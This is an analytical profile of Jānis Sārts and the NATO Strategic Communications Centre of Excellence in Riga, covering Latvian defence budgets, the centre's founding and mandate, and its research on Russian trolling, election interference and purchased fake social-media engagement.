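# Jānis Sārts: from Latvia's Ministry of Defence to the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence

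## Career in Latvia's Ministry of Defence, 1994 to 2015

Jānis Sārts, a Latvian defence official, has directed the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga since 2015 and was still its director in December 2026. Centres of excellence are international military bodies that NATO accredits but participating countries run and fund outside NATO's command structure. Sārts spoke as director at the Riga StratCom Dialogue conference in June 2026, which prompted bb.lv's *Sarts dreams of "hacking the human mind"* (2026). Before 2015 he worked for two decades in Latvia's Ministry of Defence, the last seven years as State Secretary, its most senior civil servant.

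Strategic communications is the coordinated use of words, images and actions by a state or alliance to achieve its aims with chosen audiences. Governments do this openly. In 2009, for instance, Latvia's Ministry of Defence sent soldiers who had served in Afghanistan to 60 schools to explain why the operation mattered, according to its public report for that year, *2009. gada publiskais pārskats*. A hostile information operation is a planned effort by a foreign state or its proxies to change what a society believes or does, using false, distorted or covertly spread material. An example would be a foreign intelligence service reaching the same pupils through accounts that posed as soldiers' families and invented casualty figures. Both activities aim to persuade, but a hostile operation uses deception and is intended to harm. A government may use strategic communications to respond to one.

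Most published accounts of Sārts's career reprint his flattering official biography with small changes. In the version on the website of CYBERSEC Forum, a cybersecurity conference, he "led" the defence reforms of the crisis years, with no mention of ministers or parliament. For the years from 2008 onwards, the ministry's annual reports are a more reliable source. Sārts signed their forewords, so they are hardly independent of him, but they contain dates, staff numbers and accounts that a reader can compare from year to year.

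### From history student to Brussels

Latvia regained independence from the Soviet Union in August 1991 and that November founded a defence ministry, which had no existing Latvian army to take over. Russian troops stayed in the country until August 1994. Sārts graduated in history from the University of Latvia in 1994 and immediately joined the ministry. Within three years he was director of its Defence Policy Department.

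Latvia was building its institutions with very young people, so Sārts's rapid rise was less unusual than it would have been in an older ministry. Edgars Rinkēvičs, now the country's president, became State Secretary of the Ministry of Defence in August 1997, at about the time he took his master's degree. As late as 2008, 42 per cent of the ministry's staff were between 21 and 30, according to its *2008. gada publiskais pārskats*.

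As policy director, Sārts was in charge of the annual national plans through which Latvia prepared to join NATO. The plans were part of the Membership Action Plan, which NATO launched in April 1999 for countries that wanted to join. Each year a candidate set out what it would do in five fields: politics and the economy, the armed forces, resources, the protection of secret information, and law. NATO reviewed the candidate's progress and told it where it fell short, but did not promise membership. The work was as much administrative and legal as military. On resources, for example, a candidate had to commit enough money to meet the obligations of a member and set up offices that could plan and carry out a defence budget.

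From 2002 to 2007 Sārts headed the defence section of Latvia's delegation to NATO and the EU in Brussels. NATO invited Latvia to join in November 2002, and Latvia became a member of NATO in March 2004 and of the EU that May, during his posting. He is also a graduate of the NATO Defence College in Rome.

In 2005, at Georgia's request, Sārts became its special adviser on defence reform and NATO integration plans, according to his Rīga Stradiņš University biography. Georgia wanted to join NATO, as Latvia had just done, and Sārts had managed the paperwork for Latvia's accession. The advisory role seems to have come with his job in Brussels. According to the Alphen Group's profile *Janis Karlsbergs*, Karlsbergs also advised Georgia on defence reform while he was head of the ministry's Brussels office.

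### State Secretary in a financial crisis

Latvia's defence minister is a politician who answers to the prime minister and to the Saeima, the parliament. Under the minister, a parliamentary secretary handles relations with the Saeima, and the State Secretary runs the administration. The commander of the armed forces reports to the minister. The State Secretary has a great deal of influence over how the ministry spends its money and what it drafts for others to approve, but does not decide the size of the defence budget or the law on defence.

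Sārts's biographies date his appointment as State Secretary only to 2008, but his predecessor's departure narrows it down. Edgars Rinkēvičs signed the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *2007. gada publiskais pārskats* as State Secretary in March 2008. On 1 October, The Baltic Times' *President's chief aid steps down* (2008) reported that he would become head of the president's chancery. The World Economic Forum's *Edgars Rinkēvičs* dates his departure from the ministry to October 2008, and the Chancery of the President of Latvia's *Edgars Rinkēvičs* dates his start at the chancery to the same month. Sārts therefore took over in October 2008 or, at the latest, by the end of the year.

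The Saeima approved a State Defence Concept, which sets the principles of Latvian defence, on 19 June 2008, when Rinkēvičs was still in office, so it cannot be credited to Sārts's tenure. Sārts took over as Latvia's economy was collapsing. The government sought emergency loans from the International Monetary Fund and the EU in December, and the Saeima cut the defence budget for 2009. Russia had fought a war with Georgia that August.

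The ministry's accounts, given in millions of lats (Latvia's currency until the end of 2013), show how deep the cuts were. The 2008 figure of 260.2 million lats was about 370 million euros.

| Year | Total spending | Of which capital spending | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 227.9 | 45.1 | |
| 2008 | 260.2 | 47.2 | +14% |
| 2009 | 161.5 | 14.5 | −38% |
| 2010 | 137.7 | 11.8 | −15% |
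| 2011 | 148.8 | 20.0 | +8% |
| 2012 | 139.9 | 11.6 | −6% |

The ministry's spending fell by 47 per cent between 2008 and 2010. The budget programme that paid for the armed forces nearly halved, from 180.3 million lats to 90.8 million, while spending on retired soldiers' pensions rose from 3.6 million to 5.5 million. Latvian law required the state to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence, but in the ministry's *2010. gada publiskais pārskats*, Sārts put the 2010 defence budget at only 1.14 per cent of forecast GDP.

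He set out his plan for coping in the foreword he signed in April 2009. The ministry would reorganise itself and the armed forces, and use savings on personnel to continue its investment projects, including the air base at Lielvārde, coastguard patrol ships, a sea surveillance system, minehunters and a new communications system. But the accounts for 2009 show that capital spending fell by 69 per cent and running costs by only 31 per cent. Spending on Lielvārde, which NATO was helping to pay for, rose from 1.7 million lats the year before to 3.9 million, while spending on the sea surveillance system fell from 4.5 million to 1.3 million.

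The ministry's staff also shrank, from 246 during 2008 to 202 at the end of 2009. It closed its audit and international relations departments, cut one of its four deputy state secretary posts and abolished five defence attaché posts abroad. Staff attended training courses in Latvia 184 times in 2008 and 22 times in 2009. Latvia also withdrew from the operations in Kosovo and Bosnia and from the observer mission in Georgia. The ministry's stated reasons were that the regions had become more stable and that money was short. Latvia sent more soldiers to Afghanistan, NATO's priority at the time.

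The reorganisation took effect on 1 January 2010, and the ministry called it the most radical the defence sector had seen in recent years. It separated defence work into strategic, operational and tactical levels. The ministry took over all long-range planning of which units and capabilities to build up, which the armed forces' own staffs had done before. Soldiers, 37 in the first plan, also moved to the ministry to serve in rotation alongside civil servants. The ministry also closed a property agency and merged the bodies responsible for recruitment and for the youth guard, a cadet movement for teenagers.

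The merger extended the State Secretary's authority at a time when resources were shrinking, because planners who had worked under the commander of the armed forces now worked in the organisation he ran. Sārts wrote in April 2011 that the merger had saved staff and made decisions quicker and more effective. That is plausible, because plans no longer had to pass between two headquarters, but he was judging a reform he had carried out himself.

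The reform could not provide long-term funding. In 2010 the ministry wrote a strategy for 2011 to 2014 to stand in for the armed forces' regular development plan, which assumed defence spending of 2 per cent of GDP, more than Latvia was spending. The strategy aimed only to keep the existing forces working and avoid irreversible damage. It gave priority to operations abroad, exercises and finishing the Lielvārde airfield.

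### A new defence concept

The ministry drafted the concept from Sārts's own term in 2011, after voters had elected a new Saeima. For the first time, it held public debates on such a draft, in Riga and in towns such as Valmiera and Jelgava, according to its *2011. gada publiskais pārskats*. The Saeima adopted the concept on 10 May 2012.

The state had been ignoring its defence spending obligation, which the new concept replaced with a timetable. Spending was to rise a little every year until it reached 2 per cent of GDP in 2020. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *2012. gada publiskais pārskats* reports that the government also approved a development plan for the armed forces running from 2012 to 2024, so that the ministry could again plan more than three or four years ahead. These measures did not bring in money immediately, and spending in 2012 was 6 per cent lower than in 2011. Latvia reached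 2 per cent in 2018, three years after Sārts had left the ministry and four years after Russia annexed Crimea. The annexation probably contributed more to the increase than the concept did.

The ministry also responded to its shortage of money by cooperating with other countries. In 2011 the three Baltic defence ministers agreed to integrate training and procurement more closely, and set up working groups to write common specifications for certain purchases. They signed a memorandum on splitting the costs of Baltic air policing, in which allied fighter jets patrol the three countries' airspace. Latvia also joined Nordefco, the Nordic countries' defence cooperation scheme.

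NATO air policing was the largest gain from regional cooperation. In January 2007 the Baltic ministers set out to extend it to 2018 and to study what might replace it afterwards, but in 2009 NATO committed only to 2014. At its Chicago summit in May 2012, the alliance approved the patrols for the long term. Latvia's ministry, with an annual budget of about 200 million euros, could not afford to buy and fly its own fighters. Sārts's biographies mention regional cooperation in half a sentence, but it may have done more for Latvia's security in those years than anything the ministry could have bought.

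### Cyber security and communication

From 2012 to 2015 Sārts also chaired the National Cyber Security Board. According to CYBERSEC Forum, the Board was responsible for formulating Latvia's cyber security policy and overseeing its implementation. The Delphi Economic Forum's *Jānis Sārts* assigns those powers to him personally, but they probably belonged to the Board as a whole. He was separately responsible for CERT.LV, the national institution that responds to computer security incidents. Such institutions take reports of attacks, help victims contain them and warn others who may be targeted.

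In his foreword for 2012, Sārts wrote that Latvia needed a single, coordinated policy on IT security and a stronger CERT.LV, and that the ministry would form a cyber defence unit within the Zemessardze, the volunteer national guard. Part of his job was to prepare the country to withstand cyberattacks during the first half of 2015, when Latvia held the presidency of the Council of the EU.

The cyber post did not by itself make Sārts a specialist in propaganda. Cyber security protects computers and networks, whereas a hostile information operation tries to influence what people believe and can succeed without any hacking. The two overlap in some cases, such as when hackers steal documents and publish doctored versions.

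Sārts also had authority over the ministry's communication work. In 2007, under Rinkēvičs, the ministry had created a public diplomacy unit that reported directly to the State Secretary. The unit was meant to build informed support at home for Latvia's foreign and security policy and to strengthen its influence with audiences abroad. During the cuts of 2009, the ministry abolished the armed forces' press service and took over its tasks. It also turned its own public relations department into a department of military public affairs, with one unit for the press and one for public information. By 2010, the ministry under Sārts handled public communication for both soldiers and civil servants.

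In the foreword for 2012, after setting out plans for CERT.LV and the cyber unit, Sārts wrote that Latvia would also strengthen its capabilities in strategic communications, partly by creating a NATO centre of excellence on the subject. He left the ministry in 2015 to direct that centre. Jānis Garisons, the ministry's political director, succeeded him as State Secretary. Garisons had helped argue publicly for the draft defence concept four years earlier.

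## The founding of the Riga Centre and its mandate, 2012 to 2015

In December 2026, on the Latvian public broadcaster LSM's podcast Formā!, Sārts described how Latvia came to take Russian influence seriously. He called the country's 2012 language referendum an early warning, according to Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026). He said support for what had seemed a marginal issue revealed how deeply Russian influence had taken hold in Latvian society. Russia's actions in Crimea in 2014 then changed how people in Latvia and the rest of Europe understood its methods.

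In the referendum on 18 February 2012, citizens voted on whether to amend the constitution to make Russian a second official language. About 75 per cent voted against and 25 per cent in favour, on a turnout of about 71 per cent. The amendment needed the support of half of all eligible voters, roughly 770,000 people, but received about 273,000 votes. Around 300,000 residents, most of them Russian speakers, could not vote because they were not citizens.

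Sārts was speaking almost fifteen years later, after more than eleven years in a job largely spent studying hostile influence, so his account has the benefit of hindsight. The result is also weak evidence for his interpretation. Russian was the first language of a large minority of Latvian citizens, and many of them had their own reasons to want official status for it, such as being able to deal with a tax office in the language they spoke at home. Russian state television may have increased the yes vote, but the totals don't distinguish its effect from that of ordinary discontent.

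### What Latvia proposed in 2013

Latvia announced at the end of 2012 that it was ready to host a NATO centre for strategic communications, according to *NATO to set up Strategic Communications Center in Riga*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. In February 2013 Latvia's chief of defence made the offer in a letter to the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, the NATO commander who works on the alliance's future capabilities and coordinates its centres of excellence. The commander replied favourably in April, and the Latvian cabinet backed the plan on 13 May.

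Given these dates, the referendum could have prompted the offer, but ministers gave a different reason in public. Artis Pabriks, then defence minister, argued that NATO should "improve communication with the public" about its military operations and political decisions. The new centre would research trends in communication and collect the allies' best practices. Pabriks did not mention Russia or hostile propaganda in the statement reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Latvia Approves Proposal to Host New NATO Center of Excellence*. The problem he described was closer to the one that had led the ministry to hold school talks on Afghanistan in 2009.

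The Centre was also a fairly cheap way for Latvia to contribute to NATO at a time when its defence spending was low. The Latvian Cabinet of Ministers' note *Par Ziemeļatlantijas līguma organizācijas izcilības centru stratēģiskās komunikācijas jautājumos* (2014) bases the Centre partly on a paragraph of the 2012 State Defence Concept about pooling resources and dividing responsibilities within NATO. Estonia had hosted a NATO centre for cyber defence since 2008 and Lithuania one for energy security since 2012, while Latvia had none. *Dombrovskis to Rasmussen* (Petrova, 2013) reports that when Prime Minister Valdis Dombrovskis met NATO's Secretary General in Riga in November 2013, he presented the Centre as a chance for Latvia to contribute more to the common defence.

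Latvian officials may have had Russia in mind but left it out of their pitch because NATO still treated Russia as a partner in 2013 and Latvia needed every ally's consent for accreditation. This explanation would fit Sārts's later account, but nothing in Pabriks's public case suggests it.

### What Crimea changed

When Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Latvian law on the Centre had been in force since 1 January and the Centre already had a director, so the annexation cannot explain why Latvia founded it. But it added a more urgent reason for having the Centre. In July 2014 Edgars Rinkēvičs, Sārts's predecessor as State Secretary and by then foreign minister, said that Russia's use of propaganda alongside military force in Ukraine showed that "NATO must be able to operate effectively in the information sphere". In the same statement, which LSM's *Latvia readies new Riga NATO comms center*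 quotes, he said that NATO had known for several years that it needed to improve its strategic communications.

The Centre's research soon reflected the new priority. According to NATO StratCom COE (2015), when NATO's Deputy Secretary General visited in March 2015, the Centre's leaders told him about projects on propaganda methods, the use of social media as a weapon and hybrid warfare, which combines means such as sabotage, cyberattack and disinformation. The Centre was therefore already working on hostile information operations several months before Sārts became director.

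Sārts came to strategic communications as an administrator. He was running Latvia's Ministry of Defence when it proposed a centre to improve NATO's communication, and he was still setting up the centre when Russia's war against Ukraine made hostile propaganda its most pressing topic.

### From Latvian agency to international organisation

The Centre began as a purely Latvian body supervised by the defence minister. Its first law, the Saeima's *Par Ziemeļatlantijas līguma organizācijas izcilības centru stratēģiskās komunikācijas jautājumos* (2013), dates from 6 November 2013. The cabinet appointed Jānis Kārkliņš as the first director in mid-January 2014. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The Director of NATO Strategic Communications Center of Excellence appointed* (2018), which reports this appointment, is dated November 2018, but the Latvian Cabinet of Ministers' order, *Par Ziemeļatlantijas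 līguma organizācijas izcilības centra stratēģiskās komunikācijas jautājumos direktoru* (2014), confirms that it was made in 2014.

Kārkliņš was a career diplomat with a degree in radio engineering. He had been Latvia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva and to France, and then UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information from 2010 to 2013. The ministry selected him through a competition and cited his UNESCO work on the free flow of information and the development of new media.

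At the same time, the cabinet set up a committee to coordinate the launch and put Sārts, as State Secretary, in charge. The other members were the head of communications at the State Chancellery, the commander of the volunteer national guard, the head of the ministry's military public affairs department, and Baiba Braže, a senior diplomat who later became foreign minister.

Allied representatives agreed the founding documents at a conference in Riga on 8 to 10 April 2014, according to the Atlantic Council's *Seven Allies Establish NATO’s Strategic Communications Center of Excellence in Latvia*. On 1 July, Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania, Poland, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom signed the two agreements in Norfolk. One covered the running of the Centre and the other its relations with NATO's transformation headquarters. The Saeima approved both on 14 July. A new law replaced the first one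 from 19 July, although the old rules applied until the Centre was accredited.

The North Atlantic Council, in which every NATO member has a seat, accredited the Centre on 1 September 2014. An international military organisation with the same tasks and staff then replaced the Latvian agency and began work on 1 October. Because the organisation was legally new, the cabinet had to appoint Kārkliņš again. Sārts endorsed the paperwork on 2 September.

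The centre formally opened almost a year later, on 20 August 2015. The presidents of Latvia and Lithuania attended, as did the US senators John McCain and Sheldon Whitehouse. Raimonds Vējonis, by then Latvia's president, had been defence minister when the founding countries signed. He said strategic communication had seemed "something mystical" in 2012, according to The Baltic Course's *NATO STRATCOM in Riga will make a significant contribution* (2015). His remark makes it harder to believe that Latvia's leaders had drawn a clear lesson about information operations from the 2012 referendum.

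### How Sārts became director

Under the founding agreement, Latvia appoints the director for a four-year term. The first director was to serve two terms to give the Centre continuity, but Kārkliņš left after about a year and a half. In June 2015 the ministry asked the cabinet to release him so that he could return to diplomacy at the UN in Geneva, in a request that named no successor (Latvian Ministry of Defence, *Ministru kabineta rīkojuma projekta „Par Jāni Kārkliņu” sākotnējās ietekmes izvērtējums (anotācija)*, 2015). He became Latvia's permanent representative there, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Latvia Presents Credentials to Director-General*.

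Biographies of Sārts differ on when he took over the Centre. The Delphi Economic Forum gives July 2015 and Rīga Stradiņš University gives 1 September. His successor as State Secretary started in August, according to Techritory's *Jānis Garisons*. All three dates would fit if Latvia chose Sārts in July and he started work in September. In that case, he was not yet in post when the Centre formally opened.

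It is unclear whether the ministry held another competition. Sārts was an obvious candidate, since he had coordinated the launch and knew NATO from his years in Brussels. He was also very close to the decision, as his own ministry had run the first competition. The director answers to a steering committee of the member countries, and Sārts had chaired its meeting on 14 May 2015 (NATO StratCom COE, 2015). Within months he was director. The founding agreement did not forbid this, since it bars the director from chairing the committee but sets no waiting period for a chair who wants to become director.

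By December 2026 Sārts had served for more than eleven years, longer than the eight that the agreement had planned for the first director.

### What the Centre may and may not do

NATO's centres of excellence train people, help allied forces work together, test new ideas through experiments and contribute to doctrine, the alliance's written guidance on how its forces should operate. A centre can help draft doctrine, but NATO's members decide whether to adopt it.

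The founding agreement, published as a *Memorandum of Understanding* on the official gazette's website, Likumi.lv, gives the Riga Centre the role of a "subject matter expertise hub" in strategic communications. The Centre must give priority to requests from NATO bodies, which reach it through the transformation headquarters. It then helps its member countries and outside partners as far as its resources allow. For example, a NATO headquarters might ask for a study of how a false story spread among its soldiers' families, and a member country might ask for a course for its press officers. Work in the yearly programme is free for NATO and the members, although the Centre may charge for courses. Outside partners pay what the steering committee decides.

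The agreement does not mention Russia, propaganda or disinformation, even though the founders signed it less than four months after the annexation of Crimea. The Baltic Course's report on the opening describes a more combative organisation and lists among its main objectives to "protect the public space of NATO countries against disinformation and lies". The agreement does not give the Centre the means to do that. The director can make recommendations, sign contracts within the approved budget and arrange cooperation with other bodies, but has no authority over governments, broadcasters or social media companies. If the Centre finds a network of fake accounts, it can publish its findings and advise a government on how to respond, but the company that runs the platform decides whether to remove the accounts.

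Politicians expected more of the Centre from the start. According to The Baltic Times' *NATO Strategic Communications Centre in Riga*, members of the Saeima hoped that the Centre under Kārkliņš would help a planned EU communications team, but the Centre had no immediate plans at the time to counter Russian propaganda. Prime Minister Laimdota Straujuma described the division of labour more accurately at the opening, when she said that political leaders had to turn the Centre's recommendations into policy.

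### Who decides and who pays

The countries that fund a centre of excellence, called its sponsoring nations, control it through the steering committee. No later than autumn each year, the director must draft the next calendar year's programme of work, based on requests from NATO and the sponsoring nations and suggestions from partners. The committee weighs the requests against their cost and approves the programme and the budget. Urgent requests that arrive during the year also go to the committee.

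Each sponsoring nation has one vote, and a single vote against blocks a decision. The chair is a Latvian official without a vote, and a separate representative casts Latvia's vote. The director has no vote either, but he prepares the draft that the committee discusses, which gives him considerable influence over what the Centre studies.

Each country's share of the costs depends on the number of posts it holds. The agreement capped contributions for 2015 at 25,000 euros per post, which limited the shared budget that year to 500,000 euros.

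| Founding country | Posts | Share of costs | Maximum for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 13 | 65% | €325,000 |
| Germany | 2 | 10% | €50,000 |
| Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Poland, United Kingdom | 1 each | 5% each | €25,000 each |
| Total | 20 | 100% | €500,000 |

The full cost was higher than the shared budget, which pays for travel, events, publications, software and outside contractors. Each country also pays the salaries of the people it sends, and Latvia provides the building and its upkeep. Latvia covered all costs for 2014. Even so, this was a small outlay for a defence ministry.

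Latvia supplied most of the money and staff but had only one of the seven votes. Estonia, which paid a twentieth of the costs, could block a project as easily as Latvia. A country that fails to provide its staff or money for more than a year loses its vote, and after two years its membership ends. Any member can leave with twelve months' notice, but the agreement ends if Latvia leaves.

In May 2015 the Centre's steering committee accepted voluntary contributions from the United States, the Netherlands and Finland, which was not yet a NATO member. By 2024 the United States, the Netherlands, Hungary and Slovakia had become full parties to the Centre's agreements, according to the Latvian Cabinet of Ministers' *Atzinumi 24-TA-526*. Counting the founders, the Centre then had at least eleven members. Latvia committed to long-term funding for the Centre in a cabinet order of September 2014, which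 the government proposed to amend in 2025, according to the Cabinet of Ministers' *Anotācija (ex-ante) 25-TA-857*.

### Why Sārts does not speak for NATO

NATO accredited the Centre in September 2014 with the agreement of all its members, which NATO requires before it takes any position. The Centre is still not subordinate to any other NATO entity, according to NATO StratCom COE's *Structure*.

Sārts's interviews do not state NATO policy. In the December 2026 podcast he said that Latvia was no longer Russia's top priority for information operations, because Russia had turned to larger allies where it could achieve more. He is an experienced official and may well be right, but the North Atlantic Council did not have to approve his judgement, and the founding agreement does not require the director to clear interviews with the steering committee. It would therefore be wrong to report that NATO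 no longer considers Latvia Russia's main target, and Polish or American officials could disagree with him without departing from any NATO policy.

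## Research on Russian operations and fake accounts, 2015 to 2024

On 13 October 2015, within months of becoming director, Sārts briefed ambassadors in Riga on the Centre's work for the year. According to NATO StratCom COE (2015), the programme included an analysis of Russia's information operations and possible countermeasures, a study of the results of NATO's mission in Afghanistan, and an analysis of the Islamic State group's media strategy. The Afghanistan study was close to the Centre's original purpose of improving NATO's own communication, while the other two examined adversaries' communication.

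By June 2017 the Centre had produced 18 studies of Russian information operations. Its early work mostly described hostile messages and the people who posted them. From 2019 its researchers also tested social media companies by buying fake likes and comments and counting how many the companies removed.

### Paid commenters on Latvian news sites

One of the early studies tried to find out how many of the comments on Latvian news sites came from people paid by Russia. The Centre commissioned it from the Latvian Institute of International Affairs, which worked with Rīga Stradiņš University. The Centre presented preliminary results in July 2015 and published the full report, *Internet Trolling as a Tool of Hybrid Warfare*, in 2016.

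The researchers collected 207,707 reader comments, in Latvian and Russian, posted on three news portals between 29 July and 5 August 2014. The period began less than two weeks after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, when a Russian campaign should have been active. The researchers could not see who was paying whom, so they looked for suspicious behaviour. They treated an internet address as suspect if it had produced more than 15 comments and those comments were consistently pro-Russian, repetitive, and included links to pro-Russian sites or long extracts from them. An address did not qualify if its comments joined conversations or discussed everyday subjects such as car repair.

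Only 48 of the 20,006 addresses met the researchers' criteria. They had produced 2,967 comments, about 1.4 per cent of the total and less than 4 per cent of those on the articles where they appeared. Some of the 48 may have belonged to sincere supporters of Russia with free time, and the researchers admitted that their selection involved considerable subjective judgement. They also searched for identical messages from different addresses, to check whether paid commenters were posting from several. They found 924 such messages, but 40 per cent of these were anti-Russian and only 14 per cent pro-Russian.

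To study the effect on readers, the researchers showed real examples to focus groups. Most kinds of reader were resistant, but older people were more vulnerable, as were men in their forties who often wrote comments themselves. The researchers thought comments that gave facts out of context were the most dangerous, because even experienced readers found them hard to dismiss. Some participants who rejected the comments at first saw things differently after longer exposure.

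NATO StratCom COE concluded that the commenters had little effect on their own but might, over time, reinforce what people were already hearing on Russian television and elsewhere. The focus groups are thin evidence of this reinforcement, since they can suggest an effect but can't show how common it is. The Centre said it could not reliably link any change in public opinion to the commenters. To its credit, it also published that it had not found the extensive trolling it expected, an awkward result for a centre that studies hostile influence.

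Another report, from NATO StratCom COE (2016), drew on this and other commissioned research to examine how states and armed groups used social media as a weapon and what NATO could do about it.

### Sārts's argument to the US Senate

On 28 June 2017 Sārts testified before the US Senate's intelligence committee, which was investigating Russian interference in elections. He spoke for the Centre, not for NATO.

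Sārts's statement, *Russian Interference in European Elections* (2017), starts from the "active measures" of the KGB, the Soviet security service. He argued that the Kremlin returned to these methods after it had handled information badly during the war with Georgia in 2008 and the Russian protests of 2011. Social media had made them fast and cheap and had removed the limits of geography. They exploited existing divisions in a society over migration, minorities, inequality or corruption. Automated accounts were meant more to confuse people than to persuade them, and the result was an "information fog" in which a society could no longer establish the facts.

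Sārts's example was the Lisa case of January 2016. Germans of Russian origin and right-wing extremists demonstrated over a refugee's alleged rape of a young Russian girl. The rape had not happened. As Sārts described it, the operation gave people who were already hostile to refugees a reason to protest.

His recommendations follow from this account:

- Governments should make the public aware that outsiders are trying to manipulate it, and work with the media, because people become more cautious once they know.
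- They should monitor the information space closely enough to see which foreign networks are pushing which stories, and to whom.
- They need better cyber defence, covering human mistakes as well as machines, because hackers steal material for use in influence operations.
- They should work with technology companies, because the old methods work best on the companies' platforms.

At the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing published as *Russian Intervention in European Elections* (2017), Sārts praised France's handling of its presidential election that spring. Emmanuel Macron's campaign had expected hackers and fed them large amounts of worthless material. French media organisations checked facts together, and most of them avoided the stolen documents after the authorities warned that circulating them was illegal. Sārts also cited Lithuania, where the government and media had exposed a false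 story about German soldiers raping a teenage girl before it could spread.

When the committee's chairman asked about the British election held earlier that month, Sārts replied that the Centre had seen no significant pattern of Russian involvement. He thought Russia needed time to prepare such an operation, and Britain had called the election at short notice.

### How well the testimony holds up

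Sārts told the senators that at least 8 per cent of Twitter accounts and 5 to 11 per cent of Facebook accounts were bots. Both figures came from outside the Centre, and his footnotes cite a BuzzFeed article from November 2015 and a Next Web article from February 2014. He misdescribed the Facebook figure, which was the company's estimate of all accounts that broke its identity rules. Most of these were duplicates, such as a real person's second profile. The committee's vice chairman, Mark Warner, repeated the Twitter figure at the hearing.

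Sārts gave less evidence for his claim about public awareness, though it is more important to his argument. He wrote that a society's resilience rises "instantly" when it recognises that an outsider is targeting it. He attributed this to the Centre's research but cited no study. The French and Lithuanian cases are consistent with the claim but don't establish it, since Macron won by a very wide margin and might have done so whatever the public knew about Russia.

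The election cases in his statement also vary greatly in strength, and Montenegro's is now the weakest. Montenegrin prosecutors had accused Russia of organising a coup attempt on election day in October 2016 to keep the country out of NATO. Vesko Garčević, a former Montenegrin ambassador to NATO, told the same hearing that the plotters had planned to storm parliament in police uniforms and detain or kill the prime minister. The indictment named 14 people, including two alleged Russian military intelligence officers. In 2019, a court convicted the two Russians in their absence, along with two opposition politicians and others. An appeals court annulled the verdicts in 2021, and a retrial ended in acquittals in July 2024.

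Sārts had correctly presented the Montenegrin case as an accusation. The acquittals do not prove that Russia had no part in the events, but citing the plot now as an established Russian operation would be misleading. By contrast, the evidence of Russian involvement in France has grown stronger. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over the hacking of Macron's campaign, and the French government publicly blamed the same service in 2025.

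### Do such operations change opinions?

Sārts told the committee that Russian activity succeeded because Western countries had not paid attention. Constanze Stelzenmüller of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, appeared alongside him and called the Kremlin's impact "hit and miss, often miss". She pointed out that voters across Europe had just chosen governments friendly to the EU and NATO, and warned that exaggerating the threat would make the propaganda more effective.

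The best-known evidence on her side is a study of the 2016 US election that Gregory Eady, Tom Paskhalis and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They used survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users at different points in the campaign, and checked how many posts from Russian influence accounts might have reached each user. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Strong Republicans saw the most, and everyone saw far more posts from ordinary news outlets and American politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes.

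This seriously weakens the claim that Russian accounts swung the election by persuading voters on Twitter. It is less of a problem for Sārts's view that the aim is confusion, because a person can vote as planned and still come away trusting elections less. The study covered only one platform and did not measure the effect of the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats, which reached a much larger audience through newspapers and television. Senator Marco Rubio had made this point at the 2017 hearing, when he called the mainstream media one of Russia's most powerful "unwitting agents". The Latvian study suggests that repetition across several media may work over years, in which case its effect would not show up in a single campaign.

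These replies are reasonable, but they suggest where an effect might be without measuring it. The argument about confusion is also hard to refute. If a failure to persuade voters can always count as success in confusing them, no survey result would be evidence against it. To test it, researchers would have to predict how much trust a campaign would destroy, and among whom, and then check. Neither Sārts's testimony nor the Latvian study included such a test.

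### Soldiers on exercise

An operation might also matter without changing public opinion, if it affected a small group at a critical moment. *Responding to Cognitive Security Challenges* (Bay, Bertolin and colleagues, 2019) includes an experiment on such a group. During a military exercise in an unnamed allied country, a team from the Centre played the adversary. It tried to find out what social media would reveal about the soldiers taking part, and whether it could use that information to influence them.

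The team identified every member of certain units and found the exact locations of several battalions. It learned about troop movements and the dates of the exercise's active phase. It obtained phone numbers, email addresses and photographs of equipment from the soldiers it approached directly. Facebook shut down some of the team's fake pages and profiles, in several cases within hours, but left others up throughout. The researchers stored no personal data.

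Bay and colleagues also reported that they had induced "undesirable behaviour" during the exercise. Before it began, they had said they would try to get soldiers to do things like leave their positions or neglect their duties. But they withheld their exact methods and success rates for security reasons, so readers can't tell how many soldiers did what, or whether some would have done it anyway. The experiment provides strong evidence that soldiers were giving away military information, much weaker evidence about influence, and none about whether anyone's opinions changed.

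### Buying fake likes, 2019 to 2025

The Centre's longest-running experiment tests how well social media platforms remove fake engagement. Researchers publish harmless posts from their own fake accounts, then pay commercial sellers for likes, comments, views, shares or followers from other fake accounts. Over the following weeks, they count how much of this engagement remains. They also report a sample of the accounts that supplied it to see whether the platform removes them.

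In 2018 the large platforms signed an EU code of practice that committed them to act against the misuse of bots. They were also reporting enormous numbers of removals, and Facebook said it had disabled 2.19 billion accounts in the first three months of 2019. The Centre set out to test how many fake accounts got through, which such figures do not show.

In the first round, reported in *Falling Behind*, Bay and Fredheim (2019) paid 16 sellers, 11 of them Russian, a total of 300 euros. They received more than 54,000 likes, comments, views and followers on 105 posts across Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. About four-fifths of what they bought was still online four weeks later. The researchers then reported 400 of the accounts involved, and after three weeks the platforms had removed fewer than one in twenty. Facebook was the strictest about new accounts, suspending 80 per cent of those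 the researchers tried to set up, but it did much less about established fake accounts.

The researchers deliberately used dull posts to keep the experiment out of real political arguments. Most were on the researchers' own fake accounts, and a few were old New Year's greetings and similar messages from real institutions, to which the sellers added comments such as "Hello!" Because of this choice, the tests measure how well companies police their platforms but cannot show whether a fake like has ever changed a reader's mind.

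Russian companies dominated the trade in fake engagement, but most of their customers seem to have wanted money or popularity rather than to run a hostile information operation. Bay and Fredheim estimated that customers bought more than 90 per cent of this engagement for commercial reasons, as when an influencer inflates audience figures to impress advertisers. The same fake accounts had also served 721 political pages and 52 government pages, most of them outside the West, and the researchers recognised one of the accounts as a known pro-Kremlin bot.

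The Centre has repeated the experiment several times. The table shows the percentage of purchased engagement still online after four weeks in the newest edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026). X is the current name of Twitter, and VKontakte is a Russian social network.

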